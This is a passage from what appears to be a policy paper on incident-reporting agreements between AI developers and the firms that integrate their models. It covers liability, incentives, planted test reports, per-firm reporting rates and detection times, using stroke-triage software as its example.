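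When another company runs the model, the developer depends on that company to carry out any restriction. The contract should give the host a time limit, perhaps four hours, and require it to confirm that the restriction is in place. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't enforce restrictions on them. On an air-gapped network, the developer can only ask the host to apply a restriction, and a military customer may reject the contract term.

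The agreement should also settle who decides when the model returns. The paper describes how companies paused COVID-19 vaccine trials. An investigator reported a participant's illness to the company, which informed the regulator and an independent safety board. If the company or the board found the case worrying, the trial stopped. Regulators then reviewed the board's recommendation before the trial resumed. A developer loses revenue while its model is off, so it has the same need for an outside opinion.

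### Why integrators stay silent

Voluntary reporting tends to depend on a few committed people. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two public databases that accept incident reports from anyone and offer no incentive to submit them. In one of them, the AI Incident Database, four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents recorded by May 2024. An integrator has more to lose by reporting than a member of the public, so a contractual duty alone may not be enough to get it to report.

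Liability is probably the strongest of these reasons. The firm's lawyers will expect an injured patient's lawyers to obtain the report. A clause stating that a report is not an admission of fault helps between the companies, but it doesn't keep the facts out of court. The developer could offer to pay part of any claim that results from a fault in the model, if the firm reported the incident on time. The firm should also consider its liability if it conceals one case and a second patient then suffers the same harm.

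The integrator may also fear losing customers if it becomes known for faults. The developer can leave the integrator's name out of its warnings and judge integrators by how promptly they report, not by how many incidents they have. Anonymity works poorly in a small market. If only one company sells stroke triage software, every hospital will know which company the warning concerns.

Confidentiality covers the firm's own secrets as well as the patients'. The prompt a firm writes for the model may be the most valuable part of its product, and the developer may sell a competing product. The firm could share the prompt only with a few named engineers at the developer who do no work on competing products, or send an altered version that still reproduces the fault.

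Reporting also takes staff time. A firm that reports 50 events a year and spends six hours on each uses 300 hours. If the developer supplies software that collects the prompt, version and settings automatically, and each report then takes one hour, the total falls to 50 hours. The developer could also pay for useful reports. Pratt and Tanjaya found few incentives for users to give feedback apart from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for finding specific flaws. A developer should pay only for faults it can reproduce, since paying for every report would encourage people to invent faults.

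These offers won't persuade an integrator that earns much of its income from an abusive customer. The developer then has to make continued access to the model depend on reporting and needs a way to detect missing reports.

### Testing the channel

The developer can test the route by planting reports. With the hospital's consent, it gives a staff member an invented case and a valid output reference, and the staff member reports the case in the usual way. One person at each company knows about the test and makes sure that nobody forwards the report to an authority or changes a patient's care because of it.

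Suppose the developer plants 20 test reports in a year. Fourteen arrive on time, four arrive late and two never arrive. Only 11 of the 18 that arrive include the prompt. The time stamps show which company held up each late report. Even if all 20 had arrived, the developer could only have concluded, with 95% confidence, that the channel loses no more than about 14% of reports.

A planted report can't show whether staff would notice a harm, because it starts after someone has noticed. The hospital can test this in a training exercise, using a mock patient list with one patient missing. To test misuse reporting, the developer's staff can open an account with the integrator, send forbidden prompts that both companies agreed on in advance, and see whether a flag comes back with the right user identifier.

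The developer can also compare reports per million requests among integrators with similar products, such as the four firms in this example that sell triage software built on the same model.

| Firm | Requests in a year | Reports | Reports per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 million | 80 | 2.0 |
| B | 10 million | 15 | 1.5 |
| C | 25 million | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 million | 0 | 0 |

Firms A and B together sent 95 reports for 50 million requests, or 1.9 per million. At that rate, the developer would expect about 48 reports from C and one from D. D would send no reports by chance about 39% of the time, but C practically never would. The developer should therefore treat C's lack of reports as a sign of a broken channel until C shows that the channel works.

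Firm A may have the highest rate because its staff report more carefully. If the developer punishes firms for high rates, it will probably receive fewer reports without making any product safer.

The contract can require the firm to send a monthly report even when it has no incidents to report, so that the developer can tell whether there were no incidents or the firm failed to report them. The report should state how many complaints the firm received from its customers. If C received 300 complaints and forwarded none, its staff may be dismissing complaints that the developer should see.

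Automated monitoring can't replace these reports. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services with the same number from other cloud services. People, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Only 6.6% of the human reports were false alarms, against 11.0% of those from monitors. But staff passed human reports between teams more often and took longer to resolve them, which is another reason to name a contact in advance.

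Developers should not use the 38.3% figure as a target for integrators. It comes from a study of one company, and the people who reported incidents included the company's own engineers as well as its customers. Almost half of the services were still in development or preview, when monitoring is likely to be immature. Most of the incidents also had little to do with misuse or injury. Among the severe cases the researchers examined closely, about half involved slow or failing services, and 14.5% involved invalid outputs or faulty content filters. Users often discovered the invalid outputs, so if all of an integrator's reports come from automated monitors, the developer should ask whether the integrator's customers have a working way to complain.

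A developer can test the agreement by counting the incidents it first learned about from the press, the police or a lawsuit. Suppose these made up 12 of the 30 incidents it knows of from the past year, or 40%. For each of the 12, it should find out which company in the chain knew about the harm and why no report arrived. Signatories of the EU's Code already have to search the news and incident databases, so this count takes them little extra work.

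A low share is weaker evidence of success, because journalists may have missed the same incidents as the channel. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database drew most heavily on large American and British news outlets, so it would probably miss a fault that affected only a small hospital in Slovakia. Incidents can also take months to reach such databases, so the developer should recalculate each year's share later.

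Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations set targets for the average time it takes to detect an incident. A developer should measure that time separately from the time a report takes to arrive. If hospitals typically notice lost referrals after 42 days and their reports reach the developer nine days later, stricter deadlines for passing on reports can save at most nine days. A weekly search at each hospital for referrals without an appointment could save several weeks.
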